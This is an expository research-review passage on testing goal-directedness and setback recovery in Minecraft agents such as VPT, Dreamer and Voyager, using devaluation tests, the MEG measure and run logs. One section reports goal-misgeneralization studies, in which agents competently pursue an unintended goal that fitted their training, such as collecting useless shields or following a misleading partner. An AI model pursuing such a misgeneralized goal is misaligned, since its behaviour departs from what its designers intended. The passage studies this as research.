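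A rat might press a lever less just because it feels ill or full. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains that Balleine and Dickinson dealt with this by teaching animals two actions for two rewards. An animal might press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it eat as many pellets as it likes. If it now presses the lever less but still pulls the chain, general tiredness or fullness cannot be the cause. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers fed each mouse the flavor it had been working for on one test day and a different flavor on another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for.

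The same design would work in Minecraft. Suppose an agent catches fish with a fishing rod and mines iron with a stone pickaxe. The experimenter makes iron worthless, deletes both tools and watches which ones the agent replaces. A goal-directed agent replaces only the rod, while an agent that replaces whatever is missing replaces both. The task must have no other use for a pickaxe, or replacing it would still be sensible.

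*Predictive representations* (2024) links the two kinds of behavior to two kinds of reinforcement learning. A *model-free* learner stores a value $Q(a)$ for each action, which it built up from past rewards. A *model-based* learner works the value out from what it expects to happen:

$$Q(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, V(o),$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $o$, and $V(o)$ is what that outcome is worth now. If the value of iron falls to zero, the model-based value of making a pickaxe falls at once. The stored value stays as it was until the agent has acted and been disappointed. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* reports that more recent accounts doubt this tidy match and trace habits to repetition. Imitation-trained agents fit the repetition account better, because their training contains no reward and they have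 no stored values to go out of date.

An experimenter can also break the link between the action and the reward without changing the reward's value. In *contingency degradation*, the food arrives whether or not the rat presses the lever, and rats that have learned the connection press less. In Minecraft, iron could appear in the inventory every minute regardless of what the agent does. An agent that needs only a few pieces would then have little reason to replace a lost pickaxe.

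Failing a devaluation test is weak evidence of habit unless the devaluation worked. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) shows that a feeble devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. The problem can be worse with AI agents, because a policy trained on a fixed reward usually receives no information about reward while it plays. If the experimenter sets the value of iron to zero, nothing changes for such an agent, and it is certain to keep making pickaxes. A useful check is to put free iron at the agent's feet. If the agent still picks it up, the devaluation probably did not work.

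Habits are also harder to produce in animals than the textbook account suggests. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many studies found that actions remained sensitive to the value of the reward even after long training. Long training alone is therefore no reason to assume that an agent acts from habit.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

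Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, built a small grid world in which a useful item stops being useful partway through the game. The agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield vanish. Shields earn no points, so once all the monsters are gone the agent should collect only apples.

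The researchers trained three agents, one each on games of 25, 100 and 200 steps, and then tested all three on 200-step games. Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step training games. In the tests, the agents often destroyed every monster early on. The 25-step agent still kept collecting shields and got fewer apples as a result. It shifted somewhat towards apples, but less than the 200-step agent did. The 100- and 200-step agents hardly differed from each other, and after the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

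A psychologist might call the leftover shield-collecting a habit. Shah and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but is not the intended one. Their definition concerns only behavior and doesn't require the network to represent a goal. Both descriptions can be true, but they suggest different predictions. If the experimenter put the shields behind unfamiliar obstacles, an agent with only a habit of stepping onto nearby shields should often miss them, whereas an agent that pursues shields should find a way around the obstacles.

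The two better agents show that passing such a test does not require planning either. Agents can see at every step whether there are monsters on the grid, and agents trained on longer games had experienced both cases. A reactive policy could learn to collect shields when monsters are present and ignore them otherwise. This is why devaluation experiments with animals change a reward's value only after training, before the animal can learn a separate response to the worthless reward.

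Copied behavior can also outlast its usefulness. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent has to visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. During training, a partner often showed the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and kept losing points, although its input included the rewards it had just received. It scored worse than random movement would have. It could still steer around obstacles well, so its skill was intact.

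Training on more varied games fixed several of these failures. Shah and colleagues repeated an experiment with CoinRun, a game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of the level. An agent trained that way runs to the right-hand end and mostly ignores a coin placed elsewhere. When they scattered the coins over the last fifth of the level during training, the agent then found coins anywhere. This suggests that an agent trained on games where it loses its pickaxe at many different moments could learn to replace tools only when it needs them.

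Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test on a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which reads a grid as text and moves one square at a time. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and got through in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its unnecessary moves went towards the key. The detours rarely kept it from the goal, which it reached in 98.9 per cent of these runs.

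They suspect that the model had absorbed the idea that keys mean progress from text about games. That would be a kind of human habit copied from descriptions instead of recorded key presses. Language models in Minecraft may well be biased towards pickaxes in a similar way. In a further test, the grid offered two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of these runs, against 76 per cent on identical grids without a key. With about 100 pairs of runs, that difference is too small to mean much.

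### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to reduce all this to a single measure. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them to predict it. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is the improvement over chance in predicting an agent's actions that comes from assuming it pursues a given goal. In simplified notation,

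$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right)\right],$$

where $U$ assigns a value to each outcome, $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy and $n$ is the number of actions to choose from. The maximum runs over model policies $\pi'$ that achieve some particular level of success at $U$ and are otherwise as random as possible. This allows for clumsy agents, which may pursue a goal without being good at it.

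In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model policy also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average log-probability of its predictions is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. Guessing at random gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has lost its pickaxe and can either return to the crafting table or wander on.

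A policy scores lower when its goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along one side and a wind that pushes the agent towards it. As they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, the best policy's score fell, because more policies would have done well without aiming at anything. By the same reasoning, replacing a pickaxe next to a forest is weak evidence of an agent's goal, while replacing one at the bottom of a mine is stronger evidence because few policies would manage it by accident.

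MEG does not identify the mechanism. A reactive policy that always takes the right action gets the same score as a planner. Nor can it always identify the goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an action affects a later outcome only through some intermediate one, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the later one. If crafting helps the agent to get iron only by giving it a pickaxe, then judging by the crafting alone,

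$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\text{iron}} \le \mathrm{MEG}_{\text{pickaxe}}.$$

Someone who watched only the crafting could never conclude that the agent wanted iron more than a pickaxe. This makes Okasha's point about underdetermined goals a theorem.

The score also depends on the situations in which the agent acts. A supposed goal may predict behavior well in ordinary games only because it usually coincides with the real one, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment might reveal this. Calculating the score may be intractable for large problems, and a Minecraft world is vastly bigger than the 40 squares used in their experiments.

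*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used an earlier method to estimate whether a system behaves more like an agent pursuing some goal or like a mere device. The researchers trained a policy to reach a fixed square and then moved the goal. The method classified a policy as an agent if it went to the new square or kept going to the old one, and as a device if it could no longer navigate at all. It thus separates pursuing the wrong goal from pursuing no goal, which success rates alone can't do because both failing policies miss the new square.

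Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, mainly because goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or a full stomach, and every added condition defines another goal that fits the same behavior. They conclude that a score reflects how well a formal model fits a system and is not a property of the system alone.

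Their argument weakens any claim to have found *the* goal of an agent. It weakens the pickaxe tests less, because they only compare explanations that someone has already stated. If an agent stops replacing its pickaxe as soon as iron becomes worthless, its pickaxe-making depends on the value of iron, whatever finer conditions the goal may include.

Evidence from inside the agent can help when behavior alone can't distinguish between explanations. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct a map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The map was blurred, but it usually placed the goal within two squares of its real position. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if this map had been accurate. Some would have matched by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good, but the result suggests that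 many mistakes came from a wrong picture of the world. Likewise, a Minecraft agent that stalls after losing its pickaxe might still be pursuing iron while its internal state represents it as still having the pickaxe.

The probes also detected traces of a plan. Using the activity just before the model's first move, they predicted that move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. At best, they predicted all of the first five moves 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent by guessing. But reading a plan from a network does not show that the network uses it. When the researchers replaced parts of the activity to make the agent or the goal appear elsewhere, the model's moves changed only if they did so in every layer at once. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect, so it is unclear whether the model uses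 that map to choose its moves.

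## Which setbacks the experiments allow to be seen

All of these tests need games in which something goes wrong and the agent can carry on, but an experiment's rules can prevent that. Hafner and colleagues, for example, end Dreamer's episode when the character dies. The next image the agent receives comes from a new world, so we cannot tell from these games whether it would have gone back for its pickaxe.

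### Rules on death, night and time

The table compares the rules for four systems. VPT appears twice because Baker and colleagues set a shorter limit when they trained it on rewards than when they tested the imitation-trained version. MineDojo is a platform where researchers set up their own Minecraft tasks, and its row gives the default settings.

| System | At death | Inventory after death | Night | Hostile mobs | Time limit |
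|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, reward training | Character reappears near its first spawn point | Dropped | Begins about when the game ends | Yes | 10 minutes |
| VPT, imitation tests | Same | Dropped | Yes | Yes | 60 minutes |
| Dreamer | Episode ends | Does not arise | Not stated | Not stated | 30 minutes |
| MineDojo | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Voyager | Character reappears near the place of death | Kept | Automatic day cycle off | None at the starting difficulty | 160 rounds of prompting |

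The first entry under "Night" is an inference. Baker and colleagues start each game in a new survival world, and if that world starts at dawn, as ordinary ones do, the game ends just as darkness falls. The reward-trained agent would then meet monsters in caves but hardly ever on the surface at night. An hour-long game, by contrast, covers three full days and nights.

Voyager's rules depart furthest from the ordinary game. In the installation guide published with the code, MineDojo asks users to create a world in Creative mode at "Peaceful" difficulty, which keeps hostile mobs away, and to allow cheats, which are typed commands that change the world or its rules. The program can therefore also change these settings during play. When a game starts, Voyager's code sends the commands `keepInventory true`, which lets the character keep its belongings when it dies, and `doDaylightCycle false`,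 which stops the clock so that night comes only if another command sets it.

Voyager's setup also includes a game modification that shortens the way back after a death. Its developer, henkelmax, explains in *Better Respawn* that it makes players reappear near where they died, at a distance the user can choose. *Project structure of*, an outline of Voyager's files, lists a helper called `givePlacedItemBack`, whose name suggests that the program returns placed objects to the character. An agent that gets its crafting table back this way doesn't have to remember where it left it.

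Voyager was built to explore continuously and keep acquiring skills, and these rules suit that purpose. They are much less suitable for studying recovery, because they repair or prevent many of the setbacks an ordinary player faces.

### How the rules bias the evidence

Ending the game at death removes more than the deaths. Suppose Dreamer's pickaxe breaks in a cave and a skeleton kills the character on its way up to find wood. The record will show a death, although the game also contained an unfinished attempt to replace a tool. The pickaxe losses that a researcher can follow to the end come from games in which the character survived, perhaps because the surroundings were safe. An agent may therefore seem to recover better than it would across all its losses. (The rule also gives the agent a reason to avoid death during training, which is a separate matter.)

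A badly chosen rule for ending episodes can also hide successes. Hafner and colleagues built their environment on MineRL, an earlier set of Minecraft tasks for AI research. The original version of MineRL ended the episode as soon as the player broke diamond ore. The diamond sometimes goes straight into the inventory, but sometimes it falls to the ground and the player has to pick it up, so many nearly successful episodes ended without the reward. Hafner and colleagues noticed this when people play-tested the environment, and they removed the rule.

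VPT uses the ordinary game's rules on death, so a full recovery is possible. Baker and colleagues also leave the network's memory intact after a death, so the agent can in principle remember dying and act on that. But a character that respawns empty-handed near the first spawn point is in almost the same situation as at the start of the game. If it walks to a tree and begins again, a reactive policy explains this just as well as an intention to regain what it lost. Going back to the place of death for the dropped items would be more informative, since nothing at the spawn point prompts an agent to do that.

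An agent that keeps its inventory when it dies doesn't have to regain its items. A Voyager character that dies with a stone pickaxe reappears with the pickaxe, close to the iron ore it was mining. If it then gets the iron, this shows that it can resume a task, but not that it can work through the prerequisites again. Death may even help, because a Minecraft character comes back with full health and a full stomach. One that was starving at the bottom of a pit could reappear fed and on open ground without having found food or climbed out.

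Peaceful difficulty and permanent day remove threats to the agent rather than limiting what it loses when it dies. The agent dies less often and never has to interrupt its search to build a shelter. Its success rate rises, but there are fewer setbacks to study, and an agent can seem persistent just because nothing disturbed it during a long game.

Researchers can also make the world more dangerous than usual. MineDojo provides two night settings for a task whose target is a dragon egg, which is found near the end of the game. One starts the clock at 13,000, roughly nightfall in a day of 24,000 clock steps, and lets time run. The other fixes the clock at 18,000, which is midnight. Digging a hole and waiting for morning is a sensible way to survive an ordinary night, but under the second setting the sun never rises, so the agent will wait until the game is over.

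Some settings change only how long a recovery takes. MineDojo has a multiplier for block-breaking speed, normally 1. A higher value makes it quicker to cut a staircase out of a pit or mine stone for a new tool. It also speeds up undisturbed play, so comparing two agents is fair only if both use the same multiplier.

Researchers could use the same controls to produce setbacks on purpose. MineDojo lets them choose the character's initial health and food, each from 0 to 20, and its starting position. They can also place blocks in the world. One of the platform's examples builds an obsidian frame for a portal, and similar commands could enclose an agent in a stone room. An agent with a stone pickaxe could dig its way out of ordinary stone, but it could not escape from solid obsidian however well it planned, because mining obsidian takes a diamond pickaxe.

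### Recoveries that run out of time

A short time limit turns slow recoveries into failures. Suppose that recovering takes $d$ minutes and that a setback is equally likely at any moment of a game lasting $T$ minutes. The share of setbacks that leave enough time is

$$1-\frac{d}{T}.$$

If a setback is equally likely at any moment, an agent that needs six minutes to recover will have enough time after 40 per cent of setbacks in a ten-minute game, 80 per cent in a 30-minute game and 90 per cent in an hour-long one, though it is equally capable in all three. The true shares will be lower if the agent also needs time to reach the target after regaining the lost item. They will also be lower because most serious accidents happen late, when the character is deep underground.

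Ten minutes leaves little time to recover from a setback, even at human speed. A character that dies after eight minutes has two minutes left, and the median human player needed 2.3 minutes to make stone tools. At that pace, the character would not have a stone pickaxe again before the end unless it found its old one on the ground.

Voyager's limit counts rounds of prompting instead of minutes, so it favors slow recoveries that work at the first attempt over quick ones that take several tries. A long walk back to a mine uses no extra rounds if one program can carry it out, but every failed plan uses up rounds. "Recovered within the limit" therefore means something different for Voyager than for VPT, even when both lose the same item.

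### What a success rate leaves out

Most experiments report how often an agent reached its target, but two agents with the same success rate can have completely different records of recovery. Suppose that an agent always succeeds unless a setback stops it, and that it recovers from each setback with probability $q$. If setbacks strike independently at an average of $\lambda$ per game, their number $N$ follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. The agent has to recover from all of them, so its success rate is

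$$P(\text{success})=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}P(N=n)\,q^n=e^{-\lambda(1-q)}.$$

A careful agent that suffered one setback in every two games on average and never recovered would have $\lambda=0.5$ and $q=0$. A reckless agent that suffered five per game on average and recovered from 90 per cent of them would have $\lambda=5$ and $q=0.9$. Both would succeed in $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61 per cent, of their games.

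An experimenter could tell the two agents apart by deleting a pickaxe once in every game. If the deletion affects the agents like any other setback, the careful agent's success rate falls to zero, while the reckless agent's falls only to about 55 per cent. Without such a test, a reader of the original results might well credit the careful agent with determination because its games look orderly.

Real results have the same gap. At the end of training, Dreamer found a diamond in 0.4 per cent of episodes. By that measure, a death in the third minute and a fruitless search for the full half hour count as the same failure. Adding up the items obtained better shows how far the agent got, but Dreamer's score counts each item only once per episode, so a second pickaxe adds nothing to it.

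Counting everything an agent crafts does not show which items it made to recover from a setback either. Baker and colleagues report that their human players made an average of 5.44 crafting tables in an hour. Some of these may have replaced tables that creepers blew up, but players also make a new table whenever the old one is too far away.

### What a run log would have to record

A researcher needs an entry for each setback, including the ones from which the agent never recovered. An entry for an invented game might look like this:

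| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Event and cause | Stone pickaxe falls into lava after 8 minutes | Separates an accident from ordinary use |
| State before | 1 stone pickaxe, 6 cobblestone, 2 planks; in a cave, full health | Shows what the agent lost |
| State after | No pickaxe, the rest unchanged | Gives a starting point for comparison runs |
| Time to regain the item | 3 minutes 20 seconds | Separates quick recoveries from slow ones |
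| How the agent regained it | Crafted a new one | Shows whether it varies its means |
| Final outcome | Iron after 17 minutes | Shows whether it returned to the original target |

Much of this information is already available during play. Baker and colleagues' software returns the inventory and the game's own statistics at every step, which they use for tracking but do not feed to the network. Their recordings of human players also include a file on the game's state. A program could search both sources for setbacks and compare the agents with people.

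Items can leave an inventory when nothing has gone wrong, because crafting uses up ingredients and building a pillar uses up blocks. A program that logs setbacks therefore has to exclude every loss caused by crafting or placing blocks. It also needs a rule for what counts as regaining an item. An iron pickaxe can do everything a stone one can, so an agent that loses a stone pickaxe and then makes an iron one has recovered, even if it never replaces the stone one.

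The log should include the agent's memory and inputs as well as the state of the world. Dreamer, for example, receives both its current item counts and the highest count of each item since the episode began. After it loses its only pickaxe, the current count is 0 but the highest count is still 1, so the network's input still shows that it had one. To compare it with a fresh start, a researcher would have to reset the highest count too. For Voyager, the log should also include every command the program sends, since an item supplied by a command doesn't count as one the agent regained.

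Some entries will have no recovery time because the game ended first. Statisticians call these cases *censored*. The recovery would have taken longer than the time left, but nobody knows how much longer. Suppose an agent loses its pickaxe in five games. In three of them, it replaces the pickaxe after two, four and six minutes. The other two games end three and eight minutes after the loss, with no replacement. Counting recoveries gives three out of five, or 60 per cent.

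That count treats the game that ended after three minutes as a failure, although the agent might have recovered a minute later. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to analyze survival times, counts each game only for as long as it lasted. Five games were still running without a replacement just before the first recovery, three before the second and two before the third. The estimated chance of still lacking a pickaxe after six minutes is therefore

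$$\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}\approx 0.27,$$

which puts the chance of recovery within six minutes at about 73 per cent. Five games are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same calculation works with thousands.

The method assumes that the games which ended early would otherwise have gone much like the rest. This is reasonable when a fixed clock ends the games and the losses happened at random times, but doubtful when death ends them, as in Dreamer's case, because a character without tools in a dark cave is both less likely to recover and more likely to die. The log should therefore record why each game ended, so researchers can analyze deaths separately from games that ran out of time.

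## Agents trained by imitation and reward

A log of that kind would show how often VPT loses progress and how often it recovers. Baker and colleagues reported only success rates, average item counts and a few behaviors they noticed while watching the agent play. They warn that an agent can easily lose its progress by dropping items, destroying them or dying.

### VPT's three stages of training

Baker and colleagues first trained what they call the *foundation model* to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video. It made about one crafting table every five hours of play, while their human players made more than five an hour. It also swam, ate berries and killed zombies at night, presumably because people in the videos did.

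In the second stage the model imitated a narrower set of videos, the first five minutes of recordings with descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1". It then made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but showed no new skills. Players have little to lose in their first five minutes, so these videos probably contained few serious setbacks. Baker and colleagues also tried recordings of people building a simple house within ten minutes. The model learned to make wooden and stone tools from these, but in preliminary tests an agent that began reward training from this model ended up earning slightly less reward than one that began from the model trained on the five-minute videos.

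The third stage was reinforcement learning, with rewards for the items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It ran for about 1.4 million ten-minute games, or some 27 years of play. The agent must have died and lost tools very often in that time, so when it responds well to an ordinary loss, it may be doing something it has practised thousands of times.

During this stage a penalty kept the agent close to the human-like policy it started from:

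$$L = \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pre}}, \pi).$$

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the action probabilities of the new policy $\pi$ have moved from those of the earlier policy $\pi_{\text{pre}}$. The weight $\rho$ started at 0.2 and shrank slightly after each update, ending at about 0.03. Without the penalty, the agent never got past crafting tables, probably because it forgot how to do the later steps before it earned any reward for them.

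Baker and colleagues intended the penalty to make the agent fall back on human habits, instead of acting at random, when it has no idea which action is best. An unusual setback puts the agent in that position. If it then does something sensible, copied habit is a likely explanation, even though the last stage of its training used rewards.

Training also gave it little direct incentive to attempt slow recoveries. The discount factor was 0.999, so a reward one minute away counted for 30 per cent of its full value, and a reward three minutes away counted for less than 3 per cent.

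The final agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of its ten-minute games, compared with 57 per cent for human players with the same objective. It found diamonds in almost 20 per cent of games, compared with 15 per cent for people, but made a diamond pickaxe in only 2.5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent. Four in five of the people who found diamonds went on to make the pickaxe, while the agent did so in about one in eight of the games where it found them. The published figures do not show whether the agent usually ran short of diamonds, wood or time.

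As with the careful and the reckless agent, the success rate alone does not show how well VPT recovers. On the same assumptions, an 80 per cent success rate for the iron pickaxe is equally consistent with an agent that suffers one setback in every four or five games and never recovers, and with one that suffers one setback per game and recovers from 78 per cent of them.

### Crafting tables and pillars

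Baker and colleagues noticed some behaviors, two of which look like recovery. The final agent went back to objects it had placed earlier, such as crafting tables. The foundation model could climb by building pillars under itself, as players do to get out of pits.

The agent's training explains why it returns to the table. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the table behind, but it needs a table to make the next item, a stone pickaxe. Baker and colleagues describe this as a trap in their reward scheme, since the quickest route to one reward makes the next one harder to get. Training therefore presented this problem repeatedly and rewarded the agent for solving it. They do not report how far away the tables were. If a table was still in view, a policy that reacts to the screen would have been enough to return to it.

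The pillars are harder to interpret because the foundation model had learned only to copy people, who build pillars to get out of holes but also to reach a ledge or look over the trees. It will therefore sometimes build one on open ground. To count pillar building as recovery, a researcher would have to show that the model does it more often in pits than elsewhere, and that it then resumes what it was doing. The second condition makes little sense for the foundation model, because nobody gives it a goal.

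Neither observation is a controlled test. Nobody deliberately took a table away or dropped the agent into a pit, and nobody counted how often it failed to return or climb out.

A less well-known experiment by Baker and colleagues comes closer to testing how an agent responds when its target changes, which is one way to tell the mechanisms apart. They trained a version of the foundation model on 17,000 hours of captioned video so that it could take written instructions. It gathered more seeds when told that it was going to collect seeds, and more wood when told that it was going to chop wood. But when it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and was told to make a wooden one, it often made the stone pickaxe anyway. Its inventory affected the choice more than the instruction did, as one would expect of a reactive policy or a copied habit. However, this version was only weakly steerable in general,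 and it had not been trained with rewards.

### What VPT can remember

VPT's network receives 128 frames at a time. At 20 frames per second, that is

$$\frac{128}{20} = 6.4 \text{ seconds}.$$

The network can retain some information for longer than 128 frames because it stores the results of its earlier processing. It has four *attention* layers, each of which uses what the layer below it computed for the last 128 frames. Those results contain traces of even earlier frames, so information can persist for at most $4 \times 128 = 512$ frames, or about 26 seconds.

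In practice, older frames have little effect on the agent's actions. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied the version of VPT that makes diamond pickaxes in *Interpretability in Action*. They inserted a single image of the inventory screen into the network's input and tracked its action probabilities afterwards. Once the image was more than 128 frames old, it still changed the probabilities, but only by about 0.1 per cent.

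Suppose VPT loses its iron pickaxe in lava and spends two minutes climbing to the surface for wood. Long before it reaches a tree, the network retains no trace of having had the pickaxe, and it cannot rely on memory to return to diamonds it saw earlier. It may still end up with a diamond pickaxe, because it does not need to remember its final target. Training has shaped its response to every situation so that the responses tend to lead towards diamonds.

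VPT's recovery ratio should therefore be close to 1 for any recovery that takes several minutes, much as it would be for a policy with no memory.

When VPT succeeds, it takes between three and ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues wondered how it keeps track of its progress for that long. They compare it to Clive Wearing, a musician whose amnesia left him with about seven seconds of memory but who could still play long piano pieces. A single frame might be enough if it shows, for example, a stone pickaxe and no iron one, but VPT also works when the items are in a part of the inventory that is hidden during normal play. The network attended mainly to the last three or four frames and to a few older ones, such as the frame showing the message that appears when a player makes a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggest that these older frames indicate which stage the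 agent has reached, but they call the idea speculative.

They also erased the memory at every step, leaving the network only the current image. The agent then barely managed to chop one log and could not craft at all. VPT therefore relies on more than the current image, and the few seconds it remembers seem to be essential for skills such as crafting, which takes a series of mouse movements.

Another test replaced 128 frames with plain red images while the agent was chopping a tree. When the normal view returned, the probability of the attack action rose to nearly 100 per cent within a few frames, but the probabilities for moving the camera took much longer to recover. The red frames were a kind of deliberate setback, although they removed memories instead of items. But the tree was right in front of the agent, so it could resume chopping without remembering anything.

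In their most relevant experiment, Jucys and colleagues gave VPT enough logs for a crafting table at the start of a game. A policy that could only repeat a memorised sequence would have gone to a tree first. In most games, VPT crafted with the logs and carried on. An agent that can continue from whatever it has is well placed to recover from a loss. On the first try, however, VPT picked up the logs in the inventory screen, dropped them and went to chop trees. The researchers needed more than 500 further games to see this again. They ask readers to treat such observations as anecdotes, not as proof of a mechanism.

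Some of VPT's responses depend on little more than appearance. When the researchers fixed a villager in brown clothes under some tree leaves, VPT punched the villager to death in about 30 per cent of games, apparently mistaking him for a tree trunk. They tried to prevent this by allowing an attack only when the network gave it a probability of at least 99 per cent. The agent then left the villager alone and still made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig down through grass. The rule had not changed what the network had learned about digging, but it blocked the action the agent needed, and the agent found no way around it.

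VPT chooses its actions partly at random, so one game is weak evidence of how it handles a setback. Jucys and colleagues report that a game takes about 15 minutes of processor time, so 1,000 games after a deleted pickaxe and 1,000 fresh starts would take about 500 hours, which is modest when spread over many processors. Baker and colleagues have released the trained network and the environment, so a controlled test would be feasible.

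### Dreamer and its imagined games

Dreamer's results come from the third version of the algorithm, DreamerV3. It learns a model that predicts the outcomes of actions but uses the model only in training, so it does not plan its way out of trouble during play. According to Hafner and colleagues, one network, the *actor*, picks each action during play without looking ahead. A second network, the *critic*, estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation and is also needed only for training.

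The imagined sequences are also very short, at 16 steps each, or 0.8 seconds at 20 steps a second. The critic estimates the reward that would come after that. No imagined sequence therefore covers the whole process from losing a pickaxe to making a new one. If Dreamer has learned to replace tools, it did so piece by piece, as the critic learned to assign higher value to situations where wood and cobblestone were at hand. During play, it uses what it learned through a policy that responds to its present state.

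Dreamer's state can hold more of the past than VPT's. Its network is *recurrent*, which means that it updates a summary of the game at every step and passes it on to the next. Unlike VPT's memory, this summary has no fixed cut-off after 26 seconds, but it may not preserve a particular event for long.

Dreamer was the first algorithm to find diamonds in Minecraft without training on human recordings or a hand-made series of easier tasks. It found them in only 0.4 per cent of its games, and because a death ended the game, we can learn almost nothing about recovery from that figure.

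*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that did not play Minecraft itself until its final test. It learned from 2,541 hours of Baker and colleagues' recordings of paid players. It first learned to predict the next frames of video from the player's actions, then to copy what the players did, and finally improved by reinforcement learning inside its own predicted video. Unlike its predecessor, it sees only the screen and uses the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

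### Who keeps track of Dreamer 4's progress

In tests, Dreamer 4 receives its tasks in a fixed sequence of prompts, so it doesn't choose the steps toward a diamond itself. Each prompt is one of 20 tasks that the network can take as an input, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. The sequence begins with ten logs, 20 planks and a crafting table and ends with an open-ended prompt to mine diamonds.

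Hafner and colleagues call this sequence linear and describe no rule for returning to an earlier step when the agent loses something. If its stone pickaxe breaks after it mines the second of the three pieces of iron ore, the prompt is still to mine iron ore, so the agent would have to make a new pickaxe without being told to. If the character dies while looking for diamonds, the prompt is still to mine diamonds, although the character has nothing and needs to start again with a log.

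The agent's training probably prepared it poorly for this. It learned from clips of recorded play at most 256 frames long, or less than 13 seconds. A clip that ends with someone mining iron ore nearly always begins with that person already holding a pickaxe, and hardly ever includes a trip to the surface for wood.

A prompter that checked the inventory could go back a few steps whenever something was missing. The agent would then recover more often, but the improvement would come from the prompter. The existing prompt sequence already compensates for one kind of loss. It includes a new crafting table before the stone pickaxe and another before the iron one, so the agent never has to find its way back to an old table. Because the sequence includes three tables in every game, building a new one isn't evidence that Dreamer 4 noticed it had left one behind.

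The table shows the share of 1,000 hour-long games in which each version obtained an item. The first four rows show versions that only copied people. Two of these versions started from a network that had already learned to predict Minecraft video.

| Version | Prompts | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | No | 33.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
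| Copying only | Yes | 86.5% | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Video prediction, then copying | No | 77.3% | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Video prediction, then copying | Yes | 97.3% | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Full Dreamer 4 | Yes | 96.6% | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Task prompts raised the rate at which the third version obtained an iron pickaxe from 0.1 to 16.9 per cent, a bigger gain than later reinforcement learning added. Part of this gain may come from training, where the task labels make it easier to learn what each player was trying to do. Even so, much of what looks like steady pursuit of a diamond depends on a task list outside the network.

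In games where Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, it did so after 13 minutes on average, which left about 47 minutes to find a diamond. It found one in only about 2 per cent of those games. Lack of time was clearly not the main obstacle, and there was enough left for even slow recoveries. The results don't show how many of the remaining games involved a death or a broken pickaxe and how many were only fruitless searches.

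Dreamer 4's memory covers 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. Hafner and colleagues name this short memory and inaccurate inventory predictions as its main weaknesses, and report that items in the predicted video sometimes change or become unclear. If a pickaxe can vanish or turn into something else for no reason in the imagined play the agent trains on, the agent can't reliably learn how tools are lost or how to recover from losing them.

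### Controllers that go in circles

Agents that plan with a language model often use STEVE-1 to carry out each step of the plan. STEVE-1 is a version of VPT trained further to follow short written instructions. The network receives the instruction at every timestep, so it always has its current target. But its memory, inherited from VPT, covers only 128 frames, so it can lose track of where it has been. Jucys and colleagues describe it as capable only of short tasks that take several seconds.

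In *MrSteve*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2024) argue that this lack of memory is the main reason such controllers fail. STEVE-1 may walk past a cow while looking for a tree. If it is then told to find a cow, it has no record of the first one and wanders until it happens to meet another.

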